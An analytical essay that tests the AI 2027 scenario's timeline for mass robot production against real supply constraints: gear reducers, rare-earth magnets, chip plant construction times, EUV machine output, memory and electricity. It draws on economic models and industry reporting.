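The economist Michael Kremer gave the standard account of why single parts matter so much. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, treats production as a series of tasks in which a mistake at any one of them can ruin the product. He took the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, fail. Leaving out machinery, his formula is:

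output = n × B × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here n is the number of tasks, with one worker doing each, and B is output per worker when everyone makes no mistakes. Each q is the average share of the product's value that survives a task. A q of 0.95 could mean a worker does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%.

Because the q values multiply, tiny faults matter a lot in a product with many parts. Tesla's Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts. If each part had a 99.99% chance of being good, and one bad part made the robot useless, only 37% of the robots would work. For 90% to work, each part would need a 99.999% chance of being good.

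Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so a restaurant can't make up for one good chef by hiring two mediocre ones. Scarcity works in a similar way. A robot maker that is short of knee gears can't fit extra cameras instead, and a robot without knees is worth very little however good the rest of it is. The simplest formula for this case is:

robots per year = the smallest value, across all parts, of (yearly supply of the part ÷ number needed per robot)

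The part with the smallest value is the weakest link. Kremer's model also partly supports the fast scenarios, because improving one task is worth more when all the others are going well. A company with an excellent design and plenty of everything else would therefore pay a great deal for the last missing gear. High prices attract new suppliers, though the suppliers take time to start delivering.

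Shortages can also spread, because firms use each other's products. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a theoretical paper on income differences between countries, puts purchased inputs at about half of firms' revenue. In the simplest version of such a model, a 1% loss of efficiency in every firm cuts output by 2%, because each firm also gets fewer inputs from the rest. Robot makers could run into this directly, because the machine tools that cut reducers themselves contain precision screws, bearings and motors.

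The earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan on March 11, 2011 showed how strictly this applies. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) studied the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies. Goods from Japan made up nearly 22% of these subsidiaries' input costs, compared with about 1% for other firms. When shipments from Japan fell, the subsidiaries' output immediately fell by about the same percentage. The study had no monthly production records, so it estimated output from each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico.

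Boehm and colleagues also estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between inputs. At zero, a firm uses its inputs in fixed proportions. At one, a 10% rise in an input's relative price makes the firm use about 10% less of it compared with the alternative. For the subsidiaries, the elasticity was 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and only 0.03 between materials as a whole and labour and machinery, so extra workers and machines were almost no help in replacing missing parts. Other firms that bought from Japan had elasticities between 0.42 and 0.62. They describe the subsidiaries' dependence on imports as "close to Leontief", the economists' term for fixed proportions, in the abstract of the version published in 2019.

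These estimates cover only the six months after the earthquake, and Boehm and colleagues warn that the result depends on the period studied. With more time, firms can find other suppliers or change the product, so the estimates matter more for AI 2027's thirteen-month schedule than for a five-year buildout. Most of the subsidiaries' trade was also within their own corporate groups, whose parts are often hard to buy elsewhere. A robot maker that designs its own joints, as Tesla does, faces much the same problem.

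### A humanoid's parts list

Denain and Rivière compared the world's yearly output of each part with the number in a low- to mid-priced humanoid to estimate a ceiling on yearly humanoid production. The last column of the table divides AI 2027's rate of 12 million humanoids a year by the ceiling for each part.

| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year that present output allows | Growth needed for 12 million |
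|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Gears for heavily loaded joints, such as thighs | 500,000 | 24 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | Gears common in elbows | 500,000 | 24 times |
| Strain wave reducers | Compact gears for wrists and fingers | 1 million | 12 times |
| Torque sensors | Measure the twisting force in a joint | 1.25 million | 10 times |
| High-resolution encoders | Measure a joint's angle | 1.25 million | 10 times |
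| Planetary roller screws | Turn a motor's rotation into a strong push | 1.5 million | 8 times |
| Ball screws and lead screws | Do the same for lighter loads | 2.5 million each | 5 times |
| Motion controllers | Coordinate the motors | 3.75 million | 3 times |
| Servo motors | Move the joints | 4.5 million | 2.6 times |

Most other parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. It also makes tens of billions of bearings and 31 billion tiny sensors that detect movement and tilt. The list excludes advanced chips and memory, which come from a much slower kind of factory, and the transformers that new plants need for electricity.

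The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at the six each needs in this parts list. It also makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers, enough for 500,000 robots at four each, and 12 million strain wave reducers, enough for a million robots at twelve each. The total of 22 reducers per robot is close to the bottom of the usual range of 20 to 40.

Designers might replace the other two types of reducer with strain wave gears, which are more plentiful. But even if all three types were fully interchangeable, which they aren't, 17 million reducers at 22 per robot would be enough for only about 770,000 humanoids. That would be about 50% more than without substitution, but the scenario requires a 24-fold increase.

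The practical ceiling is lower because other buyers want these parts too. Makers of factory arms use large numbers of cycloidal reducers. If humanoid makers outbid them, there would be fewer new arms, including for the plants that make cars, electronics and more reducers. On the other hand, Denain and Rivière think their supply figures for motors, screws and sensors are probably too low, since manufacturers publish little. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls demand estimates "inherently speculative" because humanoids have no standard parts list and good supply data don't exist. The ranking of parts is probably more reliable than the exact ceilings.

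### How better hands change the arithmetic

The parts list above assumes fairly simple hands. Denain and Rivière write that the current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and that reducer demand per robot could triple or more if the industry moved towards hands like that. The figure of 50 may be for both hands together, because adding 50 reducers to the basic 22 gives 72, just over three times as many, while adding 50 for each hand would give 122, five and a half times as many. Leili, the Chinese motor maker, counts 15 or 16 motors in a hand, about 30 per robot.

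The next table shows how each count would affect the supply of strain wave gears if every finger motor used one and gear output stayed at its current level.

| Finger motors per robot | Strain wave gears per robot | Humanoids a year that present output allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1 million |
| 30 | 42 | 290,000 |
| 50 | 62 | 190,000 |
| 100 | 112 | 110,000 |

If the robots had dexterous hands, strain wave gears would run short before planetary and cycloidal reducers, and the ceiling would fall from 500,000 robots to between 110,000 and 290,000. Some hands use other small gears, which would reduce demand for strain wave gears. But Denain and Rivière warn that existing suppliers may not have the right machines to make finger gears, which are much smaller than the gears in other joints.

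They also doubt that most early buyers will need such hands. Warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity, and better software has often made up for crude hardware. The robotics company Physical Intelligence, for example, has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. This is a good reason to expect plenty of useful robots with cheap hands, but it applies less to AI 2027's zones, where robots have to wire buildings, repair machines and assemble other robots. People could do the delicate jobs for a while, as they do at the start of the scenario, but the zones would then depend on human labour for longer.

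### Magnets and lithium

Small, powerful electric motors usually contain magnets made with rare earths, a group of metals that China dominates. Makers often add a little dysprosium or terbium so the magnets keep their strength when hot. In April 2025 China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including those two. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the licensing rules are still in force.

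The rules affected Optimus almost immediately. Musk told investors that month that Tesla was waiting for a licence for the permanent magnets in the robot's arm motors, where space is tight. He said China wanted assurances that the magnets had no military use. Tesla hasn't said how many fewer robots it built because of the delay. Magnets were probably a small part of the reason it missed its 2025 target, because it missed by a wide margin and had many other problems with the hands and software.

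In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, then suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. On November 9, 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to January 10, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. A separate ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States is suspended until January 27. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, says the general licensing requirements and the prohibition on exports to American military users remain.

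That prohibition would matter a lot in AI 2027, where the American zones make weapons as well as robots, giving China strong reason to refuse licences. American engineers could use motors without rare earths, but these are bulkier for the same strength, which is a problem in a robot's arms and a bigger one in its fingers. China's own zones wouldn't have this difficulty.

The total amount of magnet material would matter later. At 3 kilograms of rare-earth magnets each, which is within the range analysts usually give, 12 million humanoids a year would need 36,000 tonnes. The world makes more than 200,000 tonnes a year, so robot makers would have to take about a sixth of it or pay for new supply. A billion humanoids a year would need 3 million tonnes, more than ten times present output, and the new mines and refineries would take years to build.

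Lithium looks easier to supply. Todd repeated a suggestion that making a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's lithium production, which seems too high. Denain and Rivière put world battery output at 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the suggestion implies about 20 kilowatt-hours per robot, or a third of an electric car's battery. Today's full-size humanoids carry batteries of roughly 2 kilowatt-hours. At that size, a billion robots a year would use about as much battery capacity as the world now makes, and lithium output would have to roughly double if people kept buying electric cars. Lithium output nearly tripled between 2020 and 2024. Spare batteries for robots that work around the clock would raise the requirement, but 12 million robots a year would use only 1 or 2% of present battery output, or a few percent with spares.

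### How a cheap chip stopped car plants

Gears and magnets are obvious candidates for a shortage because they are expensive or politically sensitive. But a shortage of a cheap, overlooked part can also hold up production. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips that often cost only a few cents. Cars often contain hundreds of them, according to S&P Global (2025).

In September 2025 the Dutch government intervened to keep the chipmaker Nexperia from moving operations to China. China retaliated by temporarily banning exports of chips packaged at Nexperia's Dongguan plant, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from that plant. European carmakers expected their stocks to last "only a few weeks". Other companies made the same types of chip, but the carmakers'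 association ACEA said approving new suppliers and increasing their production would take several months, as European Rubber Journal reported in *ACEA calls for immediate resolution to critical chip supply shortage*.

Chip shortages led Honda to stop its plant in Mexico on October 28 and cut production in the United States and Canada. It made 53,646 vehicles in North America in November, 61% fewer than a year earlier. Honda estimated that the shortages would reduce its North American sales by about 110,000 vehicles and its operating profit by 150 billion yen (around $1 billion) in the year to March 2026, according to the trade site SemiMedia.

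Honda recovered quickly. It began returning its plants to normal in the second half of November, partly by finding alternative components, according to Reuters' *Honda Resumes Normal N. America Production* (2025). In December its North American output was 29% higher than a year earlier, Just Auto reports. The governments had also backed down, so the original supply was returning.

Replacing the supply took far longer. The political dispute split Nexperia in two, and the Chinese half lost access to the company's European-made silicon wafers. That half started looking for Chinese wafers in the last quarter of 2025, brought in a new production process by the end of March 2026, and reached trial production in July and August, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). In September, a year after the dispute began, the Dongguan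 plant was still recovering.

After chip shortages stopped their plants in 2021, carmakers promised to buy from a wider range of suppliers, according to the German broadcaster DW, yet four years later a single supplier of simple chips could still disrupt them this badly. Humanoid makers have much less purchasing experience and fewer suppliers to choose from. A superintelligent planner could track every part and hold larger stocks, which would have prevented most of Honda's losses, but stocks don't help much when production has to grow many times over.

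### How long past shortages lasted

Shortages have usually ended eventually, because high prices paid for new factories and engineers designed around whatever was missing. The table shows how long this took in five cases.

| Shortage | What ended or eased it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Nexperia chips at Honda, 2025 | Alternative parts, and governments backing down | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Japanese parts at American subsidiaries, 2011 | Factories in Japan recovering | About 7 months |
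| Wafers for Nexperia's Chinese half, 2025–26 | New suppliers and a new process | 7 to 11 months to trial production |
| Chips for cars, from 2021 | Carmakers adapting, and more supply | Well over a year |
| Natural rubber, from 1942 | A new synthetic rubber industry | About 4 years to build |

Shortages were brief when the factories already existed and firms only had to restore access to them. In the car chip shortage, manufacturers cancelled 11.3 million vehicles in 2021, and analysts expected them to cancel another 3.8 million in 2022 (Fortune, 2022). In September 2022, Honda was still planning to cut output at one Japanese plant by 40%.

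A robot boom would need more reducers than existing factories could supply, so it would look more like the bottom rows of the table than the top ones. But reducer plants are much easier to build than chip plants, because they work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Chinese companies are already expanding quickly and accepting low profits, as they did with solar panels. Denain and Rivière think reducer output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without any shock, and could grow 10- to 30-fold with one.

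Humanoid makers are less ambitious for now. Figure claims, according to The Robot Report, that its suppliers can easily grow to support 100,000 robots, or 3 million actuators, within four years. Yearly output in the AI 2027 scenario is 120 times that. Neither Figure nor its suppliers had reason to prepare for a boom on that scale. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* describes the suppliers of many of the most critical parts as still at an early stage for large-scale production.

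Engineers are already designing around expensive parts. *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, from the blog Evidence Engineering, interprets Figure's patents as a plan to cover 42 actuators with only seven basic designs, which would let suppliers make longer runs of each. One patent also describes removing a trunk joint and using the hips to make the same movement. The patents don't prove that Figure builds its robots this way, but the approach is inexpensive, and a superintelligence could take it much further.

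The German company Schaeffler is changing how it makes strain wave gears by forming them into shape. It has finished extensive testing and plans to start large-scale production in 2027, according to Humanoid.guide's *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox production*. The open-source robot in *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) uses cheap 3D-printed cycloidal gears, which almost anyone can make. But printed parts are less stiff and wear faster, and wear is already one of Tesla's main problems.

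Some substitutions only replace one shortage with another. Designers can replace the reducers in a robot's knees and ankles with roller screws, which Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* says are better for those joints anyway. But current roller screw production is enough for only 1.5 million humanoids a year, and screw-driven joints need more spending on sensors, which are also near the top of the list of likely shortages. A robot on wheels avoids the problem because it doesn't need hips, knees or ankles. Planners short of gears would probably choose wheels wherever the floor was flat.

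### Production three years after a shock

Denain and Rivière combine factory building times with parts supply to estimate the yearly production rates the world could reach by the end of 2030 if a demand shock came at the end of 2027. They assume that ordinary people run everything and that robots don't yet help build robots.

| Kind of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Only if things go unusually well |
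|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | About 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The estimate for humanoids is the lowest because firms have to build factories and expand reducer supply at the same time. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 adding capacity, leaving only about two years of fast production. To reach 5–10 million humanoids, several waves of new factories would have to open on schedule. More than 15 million would probably also require simple hands. These figures are somewhat lower than the 10–30 million a year that wartime growth rates alone would give.

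AI 2027 has robot production reaching 12 million a year in thirteen months. On these estimates, that would be at the optimistic end for humanoids three years after the shock. Even if reducer makers had already doubled their output by the time Agent-5 started work, they would have to raise it another twelvefold in those thirteen months to supply that many basic humanoids. Their output would have to double every 3.6 months, slightly faster than American tank production grew between 1940 and 1942. Sensor and screw makers would have to grow almost as fast at the same time.

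A mix of wheeled robots, arms and simpler humanoids could cut the number of reducers by half or more. That would bring the required growth closer to sixfold, or a doubling every five months. Nobody has expanded precision gear production that fast, but the rate is within the range American factories reached for tanks and synthetic rubber. The choice of robot could therefore affect the schedule as much as how fast new gear plants are built.

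## Would robots have to wait for new chip plants?

Chip plants have taken about 22 months on average from the start of construction to the start of production, but AI 2027 allows thirteen months for its whole robot buildout, which reaches a million robots a month. The chips for those robots would therefore have to come from plants that are already running or nearly finished. Existing plants could probably make enough of them, but robot makers would have to take capacity from AI companies, phone makers and other buyers. Making a billion robots a year would require many new plants.

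### Why chip plants are so slow to build

Chip makers build chips in layers on thin silicon discs called wafers. For each layer, machines lay down a film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away what isn't needed, clean the wafer and measure the result. A wafer of advanced chips goes through hundreds of these steps over about three months. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so they do all this in a cleanroom, a hall with constantly filtered air. VerWey (2021) explains in *No Permits, No Fabs*, a study for CSET, that plants also need stable ground away from highways, airports and railways to avoid vibration. By his figures, a modern plant uses around five million gallons of water a day, and the most advanced can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes.

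Fitting out the building takes a lot of work. Semiconductor Digest gives figures from Exyte, a firm that has helped build close to 300 chip plants. A large plant holds about 2,000 machines, each with some 50 pipes, cables and other connections, or 100,000 connections in all. Building the plant takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, or 15,000 to 20,000 people working for a year.

Few companies make chipmaking machines. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026). Shipping one EUV machine takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

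Once the machines are in, engineers have to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. As in Kremer's O-ring model, small losses at each step multiply. If a wafer goes through 500 steps and each leaves 99.9% of the chips intact, only 61% survive, compared with 95% if each step leaves 99.99% intact. Engineers find the bad steps by running wafers, testing them and adjusting the machines, and a full round takes months because a wafer takes months to finish. A superintelligence might need fewer rounds, but it would still have to wait for the wafers. Until the yield rises, the plant makes far fewer working chips than its size suggests. At a yield of 35%, for example, it makes half as many as it would at 70%.

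### How long plants have taken

VerWey measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 chip plants built on new sites between 1990 and 2020.

| Region | Average days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 21 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| Americas | 736 | 24 |
| South-East Asia | 781 | 26 |
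| World | 682 | 22 |

Even the fastest region's average is six months longer than the scenario allows. These times also leave out permits and other work before construction, and a plant that has started production may still be far from full output. But the study covers only new sites, and companies can often expand an existing site faster than they can build a new one.

The average time to build a chip plant in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while in China it fell to 675 days, or about 22 months. China's advantage is much smaller for chip plants than for ordinary factories, and a chip plant there still takes more than twice as long to build as a robot plant.

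Large plants don't seem to take longer to build than small ones. China's 32 largest, each able to start at least 100,000 wafers a month, took 655 days on average, slightly less than Chinese plants as a whole. Crews can evidently work on many parts of a plant at once. This suggests that a rich enough buyer could build ten plants in about the time it takes to build one, if there were enough machines and experienced people for all of them.

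Including design and permits, a chip plant takes 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Exyte figures in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. The article attributes the difference partly to American builders not working around the clock.

Recent projects by the largest chip makers have taken longer than VerWey's averages. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, is building in Arizona and in Kumamoto, Japan. Samsung is building in Taylor, Texas, and Tesla and SpaceX have started a Texas complex called Terafab.

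| Plant | First step | Volume production | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first plant | Announced 2020 | Late 2024 | In mass production |
| TSMC Arizona, second plant | Announced late 2022 | Planned for third quarter of 2027 | Crews installing machines |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first plant | Announced late 2021 | Late 2024 | In production |
| Samsung Taylor, first plant | Construction from 2022 | Planned for 2027 | Trial run due |
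| Samsung Taylor, second plant | Construction due from November 2026 | Planned for 2030 | Machines due from February 2029 |
| Terafab | Announced March 2026 | Target of third or fourth quarter of 2028 | First phase under construction |

TSMC's first Arizona plant took more than four years from announcement to volume production, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). Its first plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took about three, although that plant makes older kinds of chip and its builders worked around the clock. TSMC expects the more advanced second plant it is building in Japan to reach volume production in 2028.

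The second Arizona plant shows how much faster a company can start up a plant on a site it knows. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reports that the campus's first machines arrived in 2022, so the first plant took about two years from then to reach volume. In July 2026, Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reported that the second plant's machines would arrive in the fourth quarter of 2026, which would leave a year or less to reach volume. A third plant should start receiving machines in September 2027. If TSMC installs them as quickly, that plant could be producing by late 2028, in time to help the scenario a little.

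Samsung began building its Taylor plant in 2022 and meant to open it in the second half of 2024, but the plant is about two years late, according to The Tribune's *Samsungs US chip plant nears trial run in December*. Samsung still has to stabilise the yield of its newest process. EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (2026) gives early 2027 as the target for full-scale production, about five years after construction began. TrendForce blamed an earlier delay on late government subsidies. A buyer with unlimited money would avoid that kind of delay, so an urgent project would take less time than Taylor.

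Terafab, the chip plant SpaceX and Tesla are building, will test how much urgency can speed up construction. SpaceX started building a research plant in Austin in April 2026, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). Work on the $16.8 billion first phase of the main site began in October, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). Musk hopes to have a test chip by May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, but says the dates have "big error bars" (The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*). On that schedule, volume production would start 21 to 26 months after work began on the main site. That is about as fast as an average plant in Taiwan or China and faster than the American average of 30 months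 in the 2010s. Neither Tesla nor SpaceX has run an advanced chip plant, though Intel is a partner.

### ASML's limit on new capacity

ASML's output would soon limit a company that wanted to build many plants at once. ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026. According to Jacob (2026), *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*, it plans to raise capacity for its main EUV model by 30% in 2027, to about 85 machines a year, which implies about 65 in 2026. If output kept growing by 30% a year, it would double roughly every two years and eight months.

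ASML is looking for ways to increase output further in 2028, but it still expects to fall short of demand in both years. Customers wait more than a year between ordering an advanced machine and receiving it, and some already want to order for 2029 and 2030. The first phase of a second Dutch campus won't be ready until 2029. Musk says ASML and others have sped up deliveries to Terafab. Because total output is nearly fixed, faster deliveries to Terafab probably delay machines for other customers.

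How much the limit matters depends on how many wafers each machine can support. Advanced wafers go through an EUV machine about twenty times. Assuming one machine supports 25,000 finished wafers a year, 85 machines would add capacity for about 2.1 million wafers a year, enough for a lot of robot chips. The limit also applies only to new machines, and ASML's customers are buying upgrades that let their existing machines process more wafers.

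### How many chips a million robots need

Robot makers publish little about how much computing their robots carry, so the estimates below rest on several assumptions:

- Each robot has one advanced processor of 400 square millimetres. A wafer has room for about 140 of them, and at a yield of 70% about 100 work.
- Each robot has 128 gigabytes of working memory, against a world output of roughly 35 billion gigabytes a year.
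- A million superintelligent planners run the buildout, the number Kokotajlo and colleagues assume, and each uses one data-centre AI chip with 300 gigabytes of memory. A wafer yields about 20 of these much larger chips.

| What is needed | One million robots a year | Ten million robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for the robots' processors | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Wafers for the planners' chips, needed once | 50,000 | 50,000 |
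| Both, as a share of a large advanced chip maker's yearly output | 5% | 13% |
| EUV machines to make them | 2 to 3 | 6 |
| Memory for robots and planners | 0.4 billion gigabytes | 1.6 billion gigabytes |
| Share of the world's yearly memory output | 1% | 5% |

The third row uses VerWey's figure of roughly 500,000 wafers in five months for a leading chip maker, or 1.2 million a year. Advanced capacity has grown since he wrote in 2021, so the true shares are probably smaller.

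The planners are the least certain part. If each one used ten data-centre chips instead of one, they would need half a million wafers, far more than the robots would. But an AI company that had built a superintelligence would already own large data centres, which could run the planners. SpaceX plans to switch on a cluster of 440,000 AI chips by the middle of 2027, and a million chips would fill a little over two clusters of that size. Whether there is enough electricity for them is a separate problem.

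Robots could use larger processors, or two for safety, which would raise their share several times. They could also use smaller ones. Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which several current humanoids carry, is made with an older process that doesn't use EUV machines. Robots with older chips would drain their batteries faster, but a shortage of the newest processors wouldn't stop manufacturers from building them.

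These estimates do not support Musk's claim that robots need Terafab. He has called the complex an "incredibly important asset, if not a necessary asset" for scaling up Optimus, according to UNN's *Musk announced the timeline for the release of Terafab chips* (2026). He had earlier said, "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips", Just Auto reported. But a million Optimus robots a year would need about 10,000 wafers, roughly three days' output at VerWey's rate. Terafab's goal is to produce a terawatt of computing power a year, enough for five billion robots if each robot's processor draws 200 watts. Musk expects his AI company, xAI, to use the vast majority of that computing power, according to Fortune (2026), so the shortage he fears is mainly of data-centre chips.

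Processors for a billion robots a year would take about 10 million wafers, which would need 400 EUV machines at 25,000 wafers per machine a year. ASML would need almost five years to make that many at 85 a year, or a little over three if it kept raising output by 30% annually, and this would leave no new machines for memory, phones or data centres. The robots would also need 128 billion gigabytes of memory a year, nearly four times what the world makes. There would therefore be too few chips for Kokotajlo's guess of a billion humanoids within a year of superintelligence, unless the robots carry far less computing power than assumed here.

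### Taking chips from other buyers

Chip plants are much easier to redirect than car plants. A plant can switch from phone processors to robot processors without replacing its machines by changing the masks, which work like stencils for the light and define each chip's pattern. TSMC even moves production between generations of technology. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that it was converting machines for its 5-nanometre process to make 3-nanometre chips, and sharing capacity between those two processes and the older 7-nanometre one, according to 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*.

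A robot maker that used an existing chip could therefore have large numbers of them within four or five months of getting the plant capacity. The wafers would be in the plant for most of that time. A new design takes longer. Samsung finished its version of Tesla's AI5 processor by July 2026, according to *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026). Its successor, the AI6, should enter production at Taylor in the second half of 2027. Tesla plans to use the same type of Terafab chip in cars and robots, so it could send chips meant for cars to Optimus without designing a new one.

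But hardly any chipmaking capacity is idle. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, told Asterisk that AI companies were already straining TSMC, which wasn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expected within a year or two. Samsung has reportedly sold the entire output of its second plant in Taylor, Texas, mostly to the chip designer AMD, before starting formal construction (TradingPedia's *Samsung 2nd Texas Fab Tapped for AMD, Nvidia HBM Supply* (2026)).

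Robot makers would mostly be bidding against AI developers for wafers. The 100,000 wafers needed for ten million robots could instead make two million data-centre chips, enough for more than four clusters like the one SpaceX is planning. If each chip sells for $30,000, a wafer brings in $600,000. To match that, a robot maker would have to pay about $6,000 per processor, which would be a reasonable price for a robot that does a worker's job for three years. The true cost would probably be lower, because memory shortages also limit how many data-centre chips can be finished.

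Phone makers would find it harder to compete. The same wafers could make processors for around 50 million phones, or about 4% of the phones sold in a year.

In the scenario, Agent-5 runs both the data centres and the robot buildout, so it would have to choose between more computing power for itself and more robots. The choice is easy at a few million robots a year, because they need few wafers, but it becomes harder at tens or hundreds of millions.

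Redirecting capacity also works only if the plants keep running and both governments can use them. TSMC earned 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against Samsung's 5.9%, and most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan. A conflict between the United States and China could cut off much of the supply. Western export controls also prevent ASML from selling EUV machines to China. China's zones could build robot bodies faster than America's, but they would have to use older processors or buy newer ones from abroad.

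### Memory and simple chips

Memory would be harder to get than processors. It was already scarce in 2026 because AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and takes up much more wafer area per gigabyte than ordinary memory. Manufacturers moved production to it, leaving less memory for phones and computers. Micron, one of the three big memory makers, announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling Crucial-brand memory to consumers so that it could serve larger customers.

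Memory makers are now expanding as fast as they can. They accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and ASML expects its memory-related sales to rise by about 75% over the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML's biggest customers still expect demand for their chips to exceed supply until at least the end of 2028, which covers the scenario's entire robot buildout.

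Taking 5% of the world's memory during a shortage would raise prices for everyone. If memory cost $10 a gigabyte, 128 gigabytes would add about $1,300 to the cost of a robot, which most buyers could afford. Robot makers could also use less, since many current robots use 16 to 64 gigabytes. Memory is therefore more likely to raise the cost of robots than to keep makers from building ten million a year.

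The chips that control motors, switch power and read sensors come from separate, older plants that don't need EUV machines, and they cost far less. A humanoid might use about 1,000 of them, roughly as many as a car. Ten million humanoids would then need 10 billion, or about 1% of the trillion or so chips sold worldwide each year. But some types, such as motion controllers, would run short well before that point, and approving a substitute can take a long time, as the Nexperia dispute showed.

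Converting car plants would free some of these chips, but not enough if robots were built as fast as Tesla hopes. Each car given up frees enough chips for about one robot, and Fremont's planned ratio is ten robots per car, so makers would need nine more sets of chips from elsewhere. They could buy chips meant for appliances and other cars, or pay older chip plants to produce more. If that weren't enough, they would need a new plant for simple chips, which would also take about two years.

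## How quickly can electricity supply grow?

A lack of electricity probably wouldn't stop factories from making the million robots a month that AI 2027 describes. It would be a much bigger problem in the following years, when the scenario has the zones' total output doubling in a year or less.

Ten million robots drawing half a kilowatt each, day and night, would use 5 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and American power plants generate about 500 GW on average. The table adds the other main electricity loads from making ten million robots a year. All the figures are rough, and the one for making a robot could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

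| Load | Assumption | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Running ten million robots | Half a kilowatt each | 5 GW |
| Making ten million robots a year | 3,000 kilowatt-hours each | 3.4 GW |
| Making their processors | 100,000 wafers at 5,000 kilowatt-hours each | 0.06 GW |
| Running a million superintelligent planners | One data-centre chip each, at 2 kilowatts with cooling | 2 GW |

Smelting aluminium takes about 14,000 kilowatt-hours a ton, so a robot containing 30 kilograms of it would need around 420 kilowatt-hours for the metal. Making the same weight of steel from ore would take about 170, mostly from coal, and making a small battery perhaps 100. Shaping and assembling the parts uses the most energy. Car plants use roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours per car for this.

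The total is about 10 GW, or 2% of American generation. If each planner used ten chips instead of one, the planners would need 20 GW, more than everything else in the table combined. The AI company's existing data centres could cover some of that.

Supplying 10 GW would be easier if robot factories could use less electricity when demand peaks. Power companies build enough plants for the hottest afternoons, so many plants stand idle the rest of the time. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the American grid could supply about 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their annual electricity use by about 0.25%, with the cuts made at peak times. A robot factory could do that by pausing for a few hours on the days of highest demand.

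Much larger loads would come from what the robots go on to build. The world's aluminium smelters use about 115 GW on average, so doubling aluminium output alone would take more than ten times the power in the table. Steel, copper, glass, chemicals and data centres would also need more power.

### Waiting for a gas turbine

Gas turbines, which can run at any hour, provide more than 40% of American electricity, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Seeks Input on Gas Turbine Manufacturing to Increase Domestic Energy Production*. Three companies make most of the large ones, and all three have several years of orders to fill.

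| Maker | Orders in 2026 | Wait for a new customer | Expansion plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 122 GW, including reservations | Selling delivery dates in 2030, 2031 and 2032 | 30 GW a year by 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | Nearly 70 GW | Three years or more | Expanding its factories |
| Mitsubishi Power | Full through 2030 | About five years | Parent company to double capacity through 2028 |

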